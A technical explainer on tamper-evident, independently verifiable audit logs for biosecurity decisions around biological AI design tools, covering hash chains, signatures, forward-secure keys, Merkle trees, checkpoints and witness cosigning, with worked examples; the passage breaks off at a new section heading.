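# Tamper-evident and independently auditable records of biosecurity decisions in biological AI systems

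## The decisions that need a record, and who might alter it

Biological AI tools are AI systems that design, predict or plan work with biological molecules or organisms, including general chatbots when people use them for such work. Researchers use these tools to develop vaccines and drugs, among other things, but some could also help a person make something harmful. The organisations that run them, and the companies that manufacture DNA from the designs, therefore have to decide who may use a tool, which designs go ahead and when a safety check may be overridden. A tamper-evident record of those decisions is a log in which a later change or deletion leaves a trace that other people can find, although the log does not prevent the change. The operator is the organisation that runs the tool or the screening service and keeps its log.

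The need for such a log is clearest at the end of the process. A DNA supplier receives an order as a string of letters in a file. A regulator who looks into the same design a year later receives the string and perhaps a folder of forms. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither can easily tell whether the designer had a safe purpose or was after a harmful property, and proposes a signed audit trail that works across tools. The existing paperwork is of limited help because it differs from tool to tool and people can edit it. The supplier does not know who cleared the design or whether someone has since changed the wording of the clearance.

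### From login to DNA order

The developer of a biological AI tool, or a platform that hosts it for the developer, usually decides who can use it. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose stricter checks for riskier tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They acknowledge that the outcome depends on "the good-faith judgments of those making the decisions", which is a reason to record those judgments.

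This decision point exists only when an operator hosts the tool. A user who downloads the complete model can remove its built-in safeguards and run it with no operator to keep a log. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. For those tools, the first recorded decision may be the DNA order.

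On a hosted tool, the next decision is what to do with the user's request. A program checks it and allows, refuses or flags it. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, built such a screen for plans to edit human genomes, and they know of no earlier published system that had put the existing recommendations for this stage into practice. The program applies thresholds that the operator chose, and the operator's staff normally decide what to do about a flag. Carter and Butchello suggest that staff follow up with the user, or that the tool withhold its output.

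When a language model does the check, its verdict has to be saved at the time, because a later reviewer who runs the check again may get a different one. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues report that the commercial models they tested do not always return identical verdicts for identical queries, even with the randomness setting fixed. Verdicts also shifted when the deployed model versions changed between two rounds of testing. Their own screen applies fixed rules, so it does not have this problem as long as the rules stay the same.

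The researcher's own institution may also have a say. In the United States, that often means an Institutional Biosafety Committee, a local panel that oversees work with biological hazards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, wants to strengthen these committees and extend its biosafety rules to all biohazards, and it released a draft for public comment in August (*Request for Comment*, 2026). A separate federal policy on high-risk research, dated 20 July 2026, now requires institutions that take federal life-science money to assess all their proposed and ongoing life-science projects, set up a new review structure and name a responsible official, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

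None of this necessarily covers a design that exists only on a computer. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the July policy as exempting purely computational work unless it results in a biological agent that the policy covers or involves a foreign entity of concern. On that reading, a university may have no duty under the policy to review a design until somebody wants to make it.

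Physical production starts with an order for DNA, and the supplier decides whether to fill it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the routine from inside a company that sells synthetic DNA. Staff check the sequence against known pathogens and toxins, and if they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before agreeing to manufacture it. Carter and Butchello add that for high-risk orders, suppliers often ask for a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. The supplier's decision then depends partly on a document that someone else wrote and could have altered.

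Most of this screening has been voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how presidents and legislators in the United States have taken it up, with parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Labs with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not bind privately funded buyers.

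ASPR's *synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office, recommends that everyone in the chain keep records when sequences of concern are transferred. The heads of several AI companies have asked Congress for compulsory screening with recordkeeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Rules like these require that a record exist and specify how long it must be kept, but a supplier can keep a file for eight years and still edit it during that time.

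### Eight entries

Take an invented case. A university vaccine team asks a protein-design service for a design, and the service's screen flags it. By the time the matter is over, the service's log has eight entries:

1. Request: the team asks for the design and states its purpose.
2. Automatic flag: the screen marks the request and puts it on hold.
3. Identity check: a staff member confirms that the requester works at the university.
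4. Risk review: a reviewer writes down how the design could cause harm and what conditions should apply.
5. Refusal: the service turns the request down.
6. Override: a manager decides to release the design anyway and gives a reason.
7. Release: the service sends the design to the team.
8. Later review: somebody goes back over the case and records a view of it.

A risk review, as in entry 4, is a documented judgement of how a request, user or tool could cause harm and under what conditions, if any, it should go ahead. If the service had said yes at that point, entry 5 would have been an approval, a recorded decision to let a user, request, design or order proceed. Entry 6 is an override because the manager went against the safeguards' result in this case. A manager who stops a design that has passed every check is also overriding the safeguards.

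An exemption is permission that the operator gives a named party in advance for something the safeguard would otherwise block. Suppose that in January the service had allowed the vaccine team to request this type of design without a hold. A manager would then have had no refusal to set aside in March. The log for March might contain little more than a request and a release, so anyone trying to understand the case would have to know to check the January records.

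The eight entries together form an audit trail, an ordered record from which a reviewer can reconstruct who decided what, when, on what evidence and with what authority. An audit trail differs from the debugging log that most software writes for its engineers, which records events such as a process starting at 14:02, running out of memory and restarting. Engineers routinely delete old debugging logs to save space. The service's debugging log might well show that the release function ran, but it would not show that a reviewer had objected or what authority the manager had to proceed anyway.

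This requirement is called auditability in guidance for AI agents (systems that carry out long chains of actions with little supervision). Authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. For an agent that plans biological work, the record would include the instructions it received, the software tools it called, and the plans it considered and dropped. Article 12 of the EU AI Act has a narrower requirement that high-risk AI systems allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime.

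In that principle, "verify" is harder to satisfy than "reconstruct". An eight-row spreadsheet would be enough to reconstruct the vaccine team's case. To verify it, a reader needs some way of knowing that the rows are the ones people wrote at the time and that nobody left any out.

### Fingerprints and signatures

The hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data, is part of the answer. Anyone who has the data can compute it, and it changes if the data change. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of "hello" is a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

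Suppose the manager's reason in entry 6 was "customer deadline", and an outside reader computed the entry's hash in March and kept it. In June the entry gives the reason as "further evidence from the customer". The reader computes the hash again, gets a different string and knows that somebody has changed the entry, but not who or why. This works only because the reader kept the March hash where the service could not reach it. If the only copy is in the service's own database, whoever edits the entry can replace the hash as well.

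A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key, in effect a very large secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software computes the signature from the private key and the text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the text and the key, but cannot use the public key to produce a new signature. So if the manager signs entry 6, a technician who rewrites it cannot make the new version look like the manager's work. The manager can still sign a second version and throw the original away. A valid signature is also no evidence that the reason given in entry 6 was the real one.

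A lot therefore depends on where the private key is kept. In the research release of BioFirewall, the program that screens a plan also holds the signing key. The same key is used to sign and to check decisions, so anyone who can check a decision could also forge one. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues describe this as a development default and say that a real deployment needs a key kept outside the screening program and a checker who cannot sign, but they have not built this.

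### Four ways for the record to fail

The vaccine team's log could mislead a later reader in any of these ways:

- Somebody rewords entry 6. The override stays in the log, but the reason for it improves.
- Somebody deletes entry 5. The log now runs from a risk review to a manager's decision to release, which looks like an ordinary approval by a senior person. Every entry that remains is genuine.
- Nobody writes entry 6. The manager telephones a colleague, and the colleague releases the design. An attentive reader may wonder why a release follows a refusal, but there is no altered text to find, and a hash of the existing entries will match perfectly.
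- Two readers see different logs. The service shows a regulator all eight entries and shows the university a version without the refusal and the override. This fraud is called a split view. Each version can be consistent from start to finish, so neither reader will notice anything until they compare.

Tampering usually means rewording or deleting entries, and both are easier to catch than a decision that was never recorded. Mathematics applied to the log afterwards cannot supply an entry that nobody made.

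### Who would want to, and who could

The user's motive is to get the design and, if the purpose is bad, to hide that purpose. Users normally cannot alter the log, but they control what goes into it. In the threat model for their screen, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues assumed an adversary who writes the free text of a plan, chooses the order and timing of requests, and submits as many as they like, but cannot write to the log's storage. Such a user can lie in the first entry, and a tamper-evident log will preserve the lie unchanged.

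Reviewers write entries, and some systems let them correct their own. A reviewer who approved something in four minutes and later hears that it went wrong may be tempted to add the analysis that should have been there. Embarrassment or fear of losing a job could be motive enough, without any ill will towards the public.

System administrators may have no interest in the vaccine team, but they are often the people most able to alter the record. They manage the storage and backups, often the clock that timestamps each entry, and sometimes the signing keys. An administrator could cause any of the four failures alone, for a bribe, to cover up a mistake or on instructions from above. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct biosecurity risk because they can get around verification, authorisation and monitoring. An insider who can also edit the log can remove the evidence that they did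 so.

The instructions from above come from the operator's managers, who don't need to know how to open the database themselves. Their motives are mostly money and reputation. Gammack observes that a supplier who skips screening may win the order, and a manager who approves a flagged request for a good customer is under the same pressure. Penalties can add to that pressure. NTI notes that under the November policy, a violation can immediately cost a grant holder its funding and bar it from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties give people good reason to follow the rules, but they also give anyone who has broken them a reason to alter the record before an inspection.

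An intruder has whatever access the stolen account had. A reviewer's password may let the intruder record a false approval under the reviewer's name, and an administrator's password lets the intruder do anything the administrator can. The intruder probably wants to obtain a design and erase the evidence, so, unlike management, they gain little from showing different logs to different readers.

BioFirewall's log links its entries by their hashes. Its developers say this detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges, but that in the current release one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. That administrator can cut the log short, or rewrite it from any point onwards and recompute the hashes, and the check will still pass.

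## Tamper evidence: how a change to the log is detected

Most organisations protect a log with access controls, the passwords and permissions that limit who can edit it. These controls don't stop people who have permission, such as the administrator who can rewrite BioFirewall's log. Write-once storage accepts new data but cannot overwrite old data. Tamper-resistant equipment makes interference physically difficult, for example with a sealed chip that wipes its keys when somebody opens the case. A tamper-evident log may have none of these protections and rely entirely on somebody checking it for changes.

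Cryptography alone offers only tamper evidence. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that no cryptographic method can stop a person from deleting entries, and that preventing deletion requires hardware, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. It mentions Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

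In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) wanted the keeper of a log to prove its good behaviour with cryptography. They observed in their slides that commercial "write only" appliances are secure only if they operate correctly, which an outsider usually has to take on trust. They also thought it impractical to stop a dishonest keeper from destroying records in its custody, so an important log needs copies elsewhere.

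### Chaining the eight entries

A hash chain links each entry to everything before it. For the vaccine team's log, the rule is:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)`

H is the hash function, and the double bar joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The hash h_1 covers the request, h_2 covers h_1 and the automatic flag, and so on. The hash h_8 therefore depends on all eight entries.

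In a toy version small enough to check by hand, each entry is a number below 97. Each "hash" is the remainder when seven times the previous hash, plus the entry, is divided by 97. The starting hash is zero. Suppose somebody rewords the override, changing entry 6 from 54 to 55.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash after the rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Automatic flag | 45 | 32 | 32 |
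| 3. Identity check | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 4. Risk review | 71 | 6 | 6 |
| 5. Refusal | 8 | 50 | 50 |
| 6. Override | 54, then 55 | 16 | 17 |
| 7. Release | 23 | 38 | 45 |
| 8. Later review | 66 | 41 | 90 |

The toy example is easy to cheat because changing entry 7 from 23 to 16 would bring the chain back to 38 and hide the edit from then on. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement entry that would hide an edit this way.

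If the editor changes only the text of entry 6, a reader who recalculates the chain finds a mismatch at entry 6. If the editor also replaces the sixth hash, the mismatch moves to entry 7. Deleting the refusal also breaks the chain, because the hash of the override is computed partly from the hash of the refusal.

An entry's fields have to be joined unambiguously before they are hashed. Otherwise an entry with the fields "reviewer 1" and "2 conditions" could give the same hash as one with "reviewer 12" and " conditions". *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype that records policy decisions about requests to AI systems. The prototype avoids this ambiguity by putting the fields in a fixed order and stating the length of each.

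One serious limit of a plain chain is that whoever controls the storage can recalculate all the hashes, since H is public and takes no secret input. In the toy log, the administrator would enter 17, 45 and 90 in the hash column, and the log would pass every internal check. Only a reader who had kept the original 41 would notice the change.

The administrator can also shorten the log. If they delete entries 6 to 8, it ends at the refusal with a hash of 50, exactly as an honest log did at that point. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues point out that every opening stretch of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that was never longer. Their checker can therefore accept a final hash and an entry count, together a few dozen bytes, that someone has stored where the administrator cannot change them.

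### Putting a secret into the calculation

One way to stop an administrator from recalculating the chain is to mix a secret key into the calculation, which produces a message authentication code (MAC). HMAC, a common kind, builds the code from an ordinary hash function. An administrator who can write to the database but does not have the key cannot produce valid codes for a reworded log.

An outside regulator needs the same key to verify a keyed code, and could use that key to forge entries. If the regulator and the organisation that keeps the log later produce different versions of the override, both versions may carry valid codes, and a court could not tell from the codes which one is genuine. Keyed codes therefore work well within one organisation but badly between organisations that may end up in a dispute.

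A digital signature removes that difficulty because the regulator needs only the public key to verify it, and that key cannot produce signatures. The operator does not have to sign every entry, because one signature on the latest hash of the chain covers everything before it.

The public key must reach the regulator by some route other than the log. Otherwise, a forger could create a new key pair, sign a false log and store the matching public key next to the signature. Beshane's verifier does not accept a key as trustworthy merely because it sits beside the signature. The prototype also gives each caller a signed receipt for the decision. A caller who keeps it can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record.

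But the operator still holds the private key, so it can rewrite the log and sign the new version. Beshane states that the prototype does not protect against a signer who creates two histories, or against somebody who restores the whole directory to an older valid state.

### Keys that last for one entry

A thief who steals an ordinary signing key can sign a false version of the entire past. Schneier and Kelsey found a way to limit the damage by changing the key after every entry. Their logging machine starts with a secret key, A_1, and gives a copy to a trusted machine somewhere else. For entry number j, the logging machine then does the following:

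1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It computes a keyed code over the new chain value, using the current key, A_j.
3. It hashes A_j to get the next key, A_(j+1).
4. It erases A_j.

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after the override. The intruder finds A_7 but cannot recover A_6 from it, because the hash cannot be reversed. The intruder can therefore delete the override but cannot write a convincing replacement. The intruder also cannot cut the log back to three entries and close it properly, because the closing entry would need A_4. The trusted machine can recompute every key from A_1, so it will detect the damage the next time it examines the log.

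Cryptographers call this property forward security. Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001; first version 1998) also applies it to audit logs.

The protection covers only entries written before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that afterwards the intruder can make the machine write anything. They leave the designer to choose how often the machine contacts the trusted machine. A machine that intruders might take over every minute should send its entries at least that often, while a safer one can send them less often.

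The scheme also relies on someone erasing the old keys. An intruder who arrives in April cannot change the reason recorded for a March override without detection, but an administrator who set up the machine in January could have copied A_1 then. Evolving keys therefore protect well against later theft but poorly against an operator who was dishonest from the start. In the original design, anyone who holds A_1 to check the log can also forge it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this by separating the ability to create log entries from the ability to verify them.

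Crosby and Wallach assume that nobody should ever trust the keeper of the log. In their design, the keeper signs a short summary of the log after each new entry and must prove to any outsider who asks that the summaries agree with one another. This is slow with a hash chain, because checking an old entry against the latest hash means going through every entry in between.

### The same entries as a tree

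A Merkle tree takes much less computation to check. It starts with a hash of each entry, L1 to L8. The software joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash, the root, remains.

```
                         Root
                  /                \
             H1-4                    H5-8
            /    \                  /    \
        H1-2      H3-4          H5-6      H7-8
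        /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
       L1  L2    L3  L4        L5  L6    L7  L8
```

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* shows the same construction with four records. A change to any record changes its hash, then the hash above it, and so on up to the root. Crosby and Wallach put a 0 in front of the data when hashing an entry and a 1 when hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

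Suppose the university already has the root and wants to confirm that the override is in the log. The service sends the text of entry 6 and three hashes: L5, H7-8 and H1-4. The university's software then makes four calculations:

```
L6   = H(entry 6)
H5-6 = H(L5 || L6)
H5-8 = H(H5-6 || H7-8)
Root = H(H1-4 || H5-8)
```

If the result matches the root that the university holds, the override is in that log, at that position and with that wording. This is an inclusion proof. The university does not need the text of the other seven entries, and the service does not have to sign the proof, because the university can check it by recomputing the root.

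An inclusion proof concerns one version of the log. A consistency proof connects two versions. Imagine that a regulator kept the root when the log had six entries, just after the override, and now receives a root for eight. The service sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8, and the regulator checks both of these:

```
Old root = H(H1-4 || H5-6)
New root = H(H1-4 || H(H5-6 || H7-8))
```

If both match, the longer log begins with the same six entries. If the service has reworded the override in the meantime, at least one line fails, because the regulator puts the same H5-6 into both, while the old root requires the original value and the new root requires the altered one. A log that has shrunk to five entries fails too, because the regulator's old root covers six.

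In the six-entry tree, H5-6 has no neighbour, and in this example it moves up a level unchanged. Crosby and Wallach instead fill the gap with an empty marker, and Beshane's prototype repeats the last hash. The reader's software only has to follow the same rule as the log.

The saving grows with the log. Each time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the inclusion proof gains one hash. Twenty doublings make 1,048,576, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, that proof is 640 bytes. In a plain chain of the same length, a reader checking a randomly chosen entry would need about half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison for 80 million entries, their prototype returned a complete proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

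Merkle trees were already well known for fixed collections of data. Crosby and Wallach added the history tree, a version for a growing log that lets the operator efficiently prove that snapshots taken at different times are consistent about past entries. Once a branch is full, its hash never changes, so the operator can copy full branches to write-once storage.

The tree can be extended so that each branch summarizes the entries below it. A biosecurity service could use this to mark every override. A branch would carry the mark if any entry under it did, so an outside reader could ask for all the overrides and check that no marked entry was missing from the list. The same method lets an operator delete expired records and prove that it removed only those. The method depends on correct marking, so an override that a manager enters as an ordinary approval will not appear in the list, and neither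 will one that nobody enters.

None of this needs much computing power. On an Apple M4 Pro, Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds and checked an inclusion proof in about 4 microseconds. Writing to disk was much slower. When the prototype held back each answer until the record was safely on disk, the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, and throughput fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. This slowdown hardly matters for a service whose reviewers take hours over a flagged design. The operator of a general chatbot that screens thousands of requests a second might have to spread them over several logs, or accept that a crash could erase the latest entries.

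The greater demand is on people's attention. If the keeper knows that nobody will ever check a particular summary, it can tamper with the entries behind it, and Crosby and Wallach say the log is then no longer tamper-evident. They don't require outsiders to check everything, because random checks are very likely to expose repeated tampering as long as every summary has some chance of inspection and at least one checker is honest.

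### BioFirewall's log and keys

BioFirewall is a working example of these methods in a research release. It examines five features of a genome-editing plan: what it would insert, where in the genome, what kind of edit it would use, whether the change would be heritable, and how large the change would be.

Every decision comes with a "design passport", which contains the verdict, a hash of the inputs, the version of the rules and the user's level of access. The program protects the passport with HMAC, so changing the recorded verdict makes the check fail. The passport also covers the full plan, so a user cannot obtain one for a harmless design and attach it to another. In the developers' integration, the software will not send a plan on for DNA synthesis without a valid passport that allows it.

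The developers call the passport "signed", but HMAC uses the same key to create and check a code, so anyone who can check a decision can also forge one. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues say that a passport made with the default key shows only that nobody without access to the running program has altered it. Each such passport contains a notice that it used the development key, and a recipient can set its software to reject passports with that notice. Whoever installs the release decides whether to do so. For real use, the developers call for a key in a hardware security module (a device built to keep keys from being copied out) or a managed secret store, and a documented procedure for replacing and cancelling keys.

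Because the log is a hash chain, its administrator can rewrite it unnoticed. It can also run with a key, which would expose changes by anyone who can write to the storage but lacks the key. By the paper's own threat model, only a reader who got the latest hash from an independent source can detect tampering "without trusting the store", though one figure caption claims this for readers in general. The developers' remedy is to publish the latest hash at intervals to a store that a second party runs. They provide a connection for such a store but do not operate one.

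BioFirewall also uses past log entries to detect users who split a worrying plan into requests that each look harmless. In the developers' test, it caught all 120 attacks of this kind that they had constructed. Because this check relies on the log, altered entries could weaken later screening as well as mislead inspectors. The developers have not run a penetration test on a deployed installation, and there is no evidence yet of how well the log would resist tampering by a determined insider.

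### Records that outlast their algorithms

DNA suppliers under the November policy will have to keep records for at least eight years, and cryptographic algorithms can become insecure in that time. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 paper names DES and SHA-1 as examples of suitable algorithms, but neither is now safe for a new log.

Suppose that in 2031 somebody finds a way to calculate private keys from public keys in the signature system that the vaccine team's log used. That person could write a version without the refusal, date it March 2026 and sign it. Both the genuine signature and the forged one would pass the check. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know which signature existed before 2031.

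A hash does not show when a file was written. In their own research, BioFirewall's developers published hashes of the files that set out their test criteria. They concede that the hashes confirm which files they used, but not that they wrote the criteria before seeing the results.

A timestamp from an independent service, which signs the log's root together with the current time, fills this gap. Before the original signature system becomes weak, the operator obtains a second timestamp that uses a stronger system and covers the root, the old signature and the first timestamp. If the second timestamp dates from 2027, a reader in 2034 can use it to confirm that the old signature existed in 2027, when nobody could have forged it. One timestamp on a Merkle root covers every entry under it, whether there are eight or a million.

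The operator has to renew a timestamp before the old system breaks, because a timestamp added afterwards could just as well cover a forgery. If the hash function is weakening, the operator must also rehash the full entries with a new function, since a fresh timestamp on the old root would still depend on the old hash. The reader has to trust the timestamping service about the time, which is a reason to use more than one service.

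This became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

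An operator cannot tell from the statement whether its own signature system is affected. The cautious course is to assume that it might be and to put a post-quantum timestamp on existing logs now, while the old signatures still count as evidence. For national security systems, the US National Security Agency requires ML-DSA-87 for signatures, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, and SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. Biological AI services do not generally fall under those rules, but they could adopt the same algorithms. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 for the Ed25519 signatures in Beshane's prototype, but the difference hardly matters to an operator that signs one root an hour.

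New attacks can weaken post-quantum algorithms too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported an attack, found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. On 30 November the company disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the US standards, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. ML-DSA belongs to the family of schemes built on that mathematics. According to iTnews, an independent panel of cryptographers judged that the attack falls far short of compromising the standards and urged organisations to keep migrating.

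An operator can protect against a break in one signature system by signing each root with two that depend on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. It should also store the algorithm's name with every signature and use software that can switch to another algorithm. Hashes that outsiders already hold are less exposed to a broken signature system. If a regulator recorded the log's root in 2026 and kept it safe, a later break would not help anyone change the entries behind it without detection, provided the hash function was still sound.

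## Independent verification: checking the log without trusting its keeper

A regulator who has kept an old root can catch a later change however dishonest the operator is. Many arrangements that people call independent verification don't give the outsider even that much. The name fits only if these conditions hold:

1. The check follows a published method, so anyone can write software to carry it out.
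2. The check needs no secret that the operator holds.
3. The checker has some evidence, such as an old root, that the operator cannot alter.

BioFirewall meets the first condition because its code is open. It fails the second because its passport key is shared, and its log fails the third until an outside party keeps the latest hash.

Suppose the protein-design service gives an auditor a login to its dashboard, which shows the vaccine team's eight entries and a green tick beside the words "chain verified". The operator's own server ran that check, so the auditor has learned very little. Downloading the entries and checking them with other software would be better, but that check would also pass if an administrator had recalculated the whole chain the night before. To detect this, the auditor needs a record from before the recalculation, such as the root and the number of entries written down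 at every visit.

A subsidiary with its own staff and passwords could keep the log. This would help protect it from a rogue administrator at the service, but would do little against the parent company's managers, who can give orders to both firms and dismiss anyone who refuses.

A regulator who has no access to the system and only receives a spreadsheet every quarter may be better off than the auditor. The regulator keeps the spreadsheets on its own computers, so comparing the June file with the March one will reveal a reworded override. The regulator still cannot tell whether a spreadsheet contains the whole log, or whether the university received the same one. The operator can partly address the first problem by sending a signed statement of the log's length and root with each export.

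### Checkpoints

That signed statement is a checkpoint. In *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020), it consists of the root, the number of entries, the time, and the operator's signature over those three. It takes up 112 bytes. One checkpoint a day for eight years, the period for which US rules will require DNA suppliers to keep records, comes to about 330 kilobytes. With the much longer ML-DSA-87 signatures, the total would still be under 14 megabytes, so a reader can easily keep them all.

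For the protein-design service, a daily routine could go like this:

1. At midnight the service's software computes the root of all the entries so far.
2. It signs the root, the number of entries and the time.
3. It sends the result to the regulator, the university and anyone else entitled to it.
4. Each recipient checks the signature and asks for a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it holds to the new one.
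5. If the proof passes, the recipient stores the new checkpoint on its own systems and keeps the old one.

The toy hash chain shows what independent verification catches. The manager records the override on Tuesday morning, and by midnight the log has six entries. The release and then the review follow on Wednesday. At some point, the manager may change the reason in entry 6, which changes the number 54 to 55.

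| What the manager does | Tuesday's checkpoint | Wednesday's checkpoint | Regulator's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves entry 6 alone | 6 entries, hash 16 | 8 entries, hash 41 | Passes |
| Changes it on Wednesday | 6 entries, hash 16 | 8 entries, hash 90 | Fails, because the sixth hash is now 17 |
| Changes it on Tuesday afternoon | 6 entries, hash 17 | 8 entries, hash 90 | Passes |

If the service changes past records on Wednesday, it cannot produce a valid consistency proof. The regulator then holds two statements, both signed by the service, that could not both have come from an append-only log. Anyone with the public key can verify the signatures, so a court would not have to take the regulator's word for what the log used to contain.

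A change to entry 6 on Tuesday afternoon would go undetected, because the first checkpoint to cover the entry already includes the new wording and nobody outside ever held evidence of the old wording. Changes made before the log's first checkpoint are undetectable for the same reason. An operator that starts publishing checkpoints in June could have altered entries in May.

Insiders can therefore alter entries made since the last checkpoint without being detected, until the next one is issued. Large online services batch their entries to save work, but a biosecurity service whose staff make a few dozen decisions a day could issue a checkpoint after every decision. Signed receipts like those in Beshane's prototype help less here, because a receipt goes to whoever made the request, and for an internal override that is the operator's own staff.

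### Split views and witnesses

Checkpoints alone do not stop the operator from keeping two logs. In the split view described earlier, the university sees a version without the refusal and the override. In toy numbers, that version has six entries and ends at hash 36, while the regulator's version had hash 16 at six entries. The service signs checkpoints for both versions and only appends entries to each, so every consistency proof that either reader requests will keep passing. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that an operator can always maintain a split view if its readers talk only to the operator.

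Readers can compare checkpoints with one another to detect whether the keeper has shown them different versions of the log. Engineers call this gossip, and a regulator and a university could do it by email. It works badly for readers who don't know of each other, and it exposes the fraud only after somebody has relied on the false version.

A witness is an independent party that does the comparing for everyone. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) set out an early design in which many witnesses jointly sign each statement. Meiklejohn and colleagues simplified it so that the witnesses never have to communicate with one another:

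1. The operator sends its new checkpoint to a witness.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and sends back the latest checkpoint that it already holds.
3. The operator replies with a consistency proof between the two.
4. If the proof passes, the witness stores the new checkpoint and countersigns it for any reader who asks. If the proof fails, the witness can pass both checkpoints to an auditor.

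Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have countersigned it. An honest witness that has stored the regulator's checkpoint (six entries, hash 16) will not countersign the university's (six entries, hash 36), because no proof connects them. The university then rejects the false version at once.

Witnesses see only hashes, not the log entries. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* from transparency.dev gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware (the software built into devices) was legitimate. This is partly an advantage for biosecurity, since a witness doesn't need access to sensitive designs. But a witness cannot detect a false reason in entry 6 or restore the text if the operator destroys the log.

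### How many dishonest witnesses a rule can stand

Suppose there are n witnesses, readers require k countersignatures, and f of the witnesses are dishonest. To pass off two versions, the operator needs k countersignatures on each, or 2k in all. An honest witness signs only one version, while a dishonest one may sign both, so the operator can collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f. The fraud is impossible if 2k is larger than that. The greatest number of dishonest witnesses that the rule can stand is:

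`f = 2k − n − 1`

A stricter rule stands more dishonesty but fails more easily when witnesses are offline. For seven witnesses, each online 99% of the time and failing independently of the others, the figures are:

| Countersignatures required | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Absent witnesses tolerated | Chance that enough are online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0 | 3 | 99.99997% |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 | 99.997% |
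| 6 of 7 | 4 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 7 of 7 | 6 | 0 | 93.2% |

If a log requires signatures from only a bare majority of its witnesses, such as four of seven, one dishonest witness can get two conflicting versions approved. When three honest witnesses have seen one version and three have seen the other, the dishonest witness can sign both, giving each the four signatures it needs. Requiring every witness to sign prevents this if at least one is honest, but it also lets any witness hold up the log by refusing to sign.

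Meiklejohn and colleagues reach the same limits in their proof. Their standard case requires 2F + 1 countersignatures from 3F + 1 witnesses and tolerates F dishonest ones. If those F stay silent, all the honest witnesses have to be online, which they consider unrealistic. This is a serious problem for a web browser that must load a page in a fraction of a second. A biosecurity service can try again an hour later, so requiring countersignatures from six of seven witnesses looks practical. The service should decide beforehand whether to keep releasing flagged designs when countersignatures are missing, because an operator with something to hide could claim an outage.

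The arithmetic assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the operator can give the regulator one list and the university another, each version of the log can have its own witnesses. The arithmetic also assumes that the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev reports 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source computers that trusted custodians run in different places. It also says that one team at Google, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network. The custodians give some protection against pressure on that team, but a reader worried about the team itself should count the 15 devices as one witness.

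### Who sets the date

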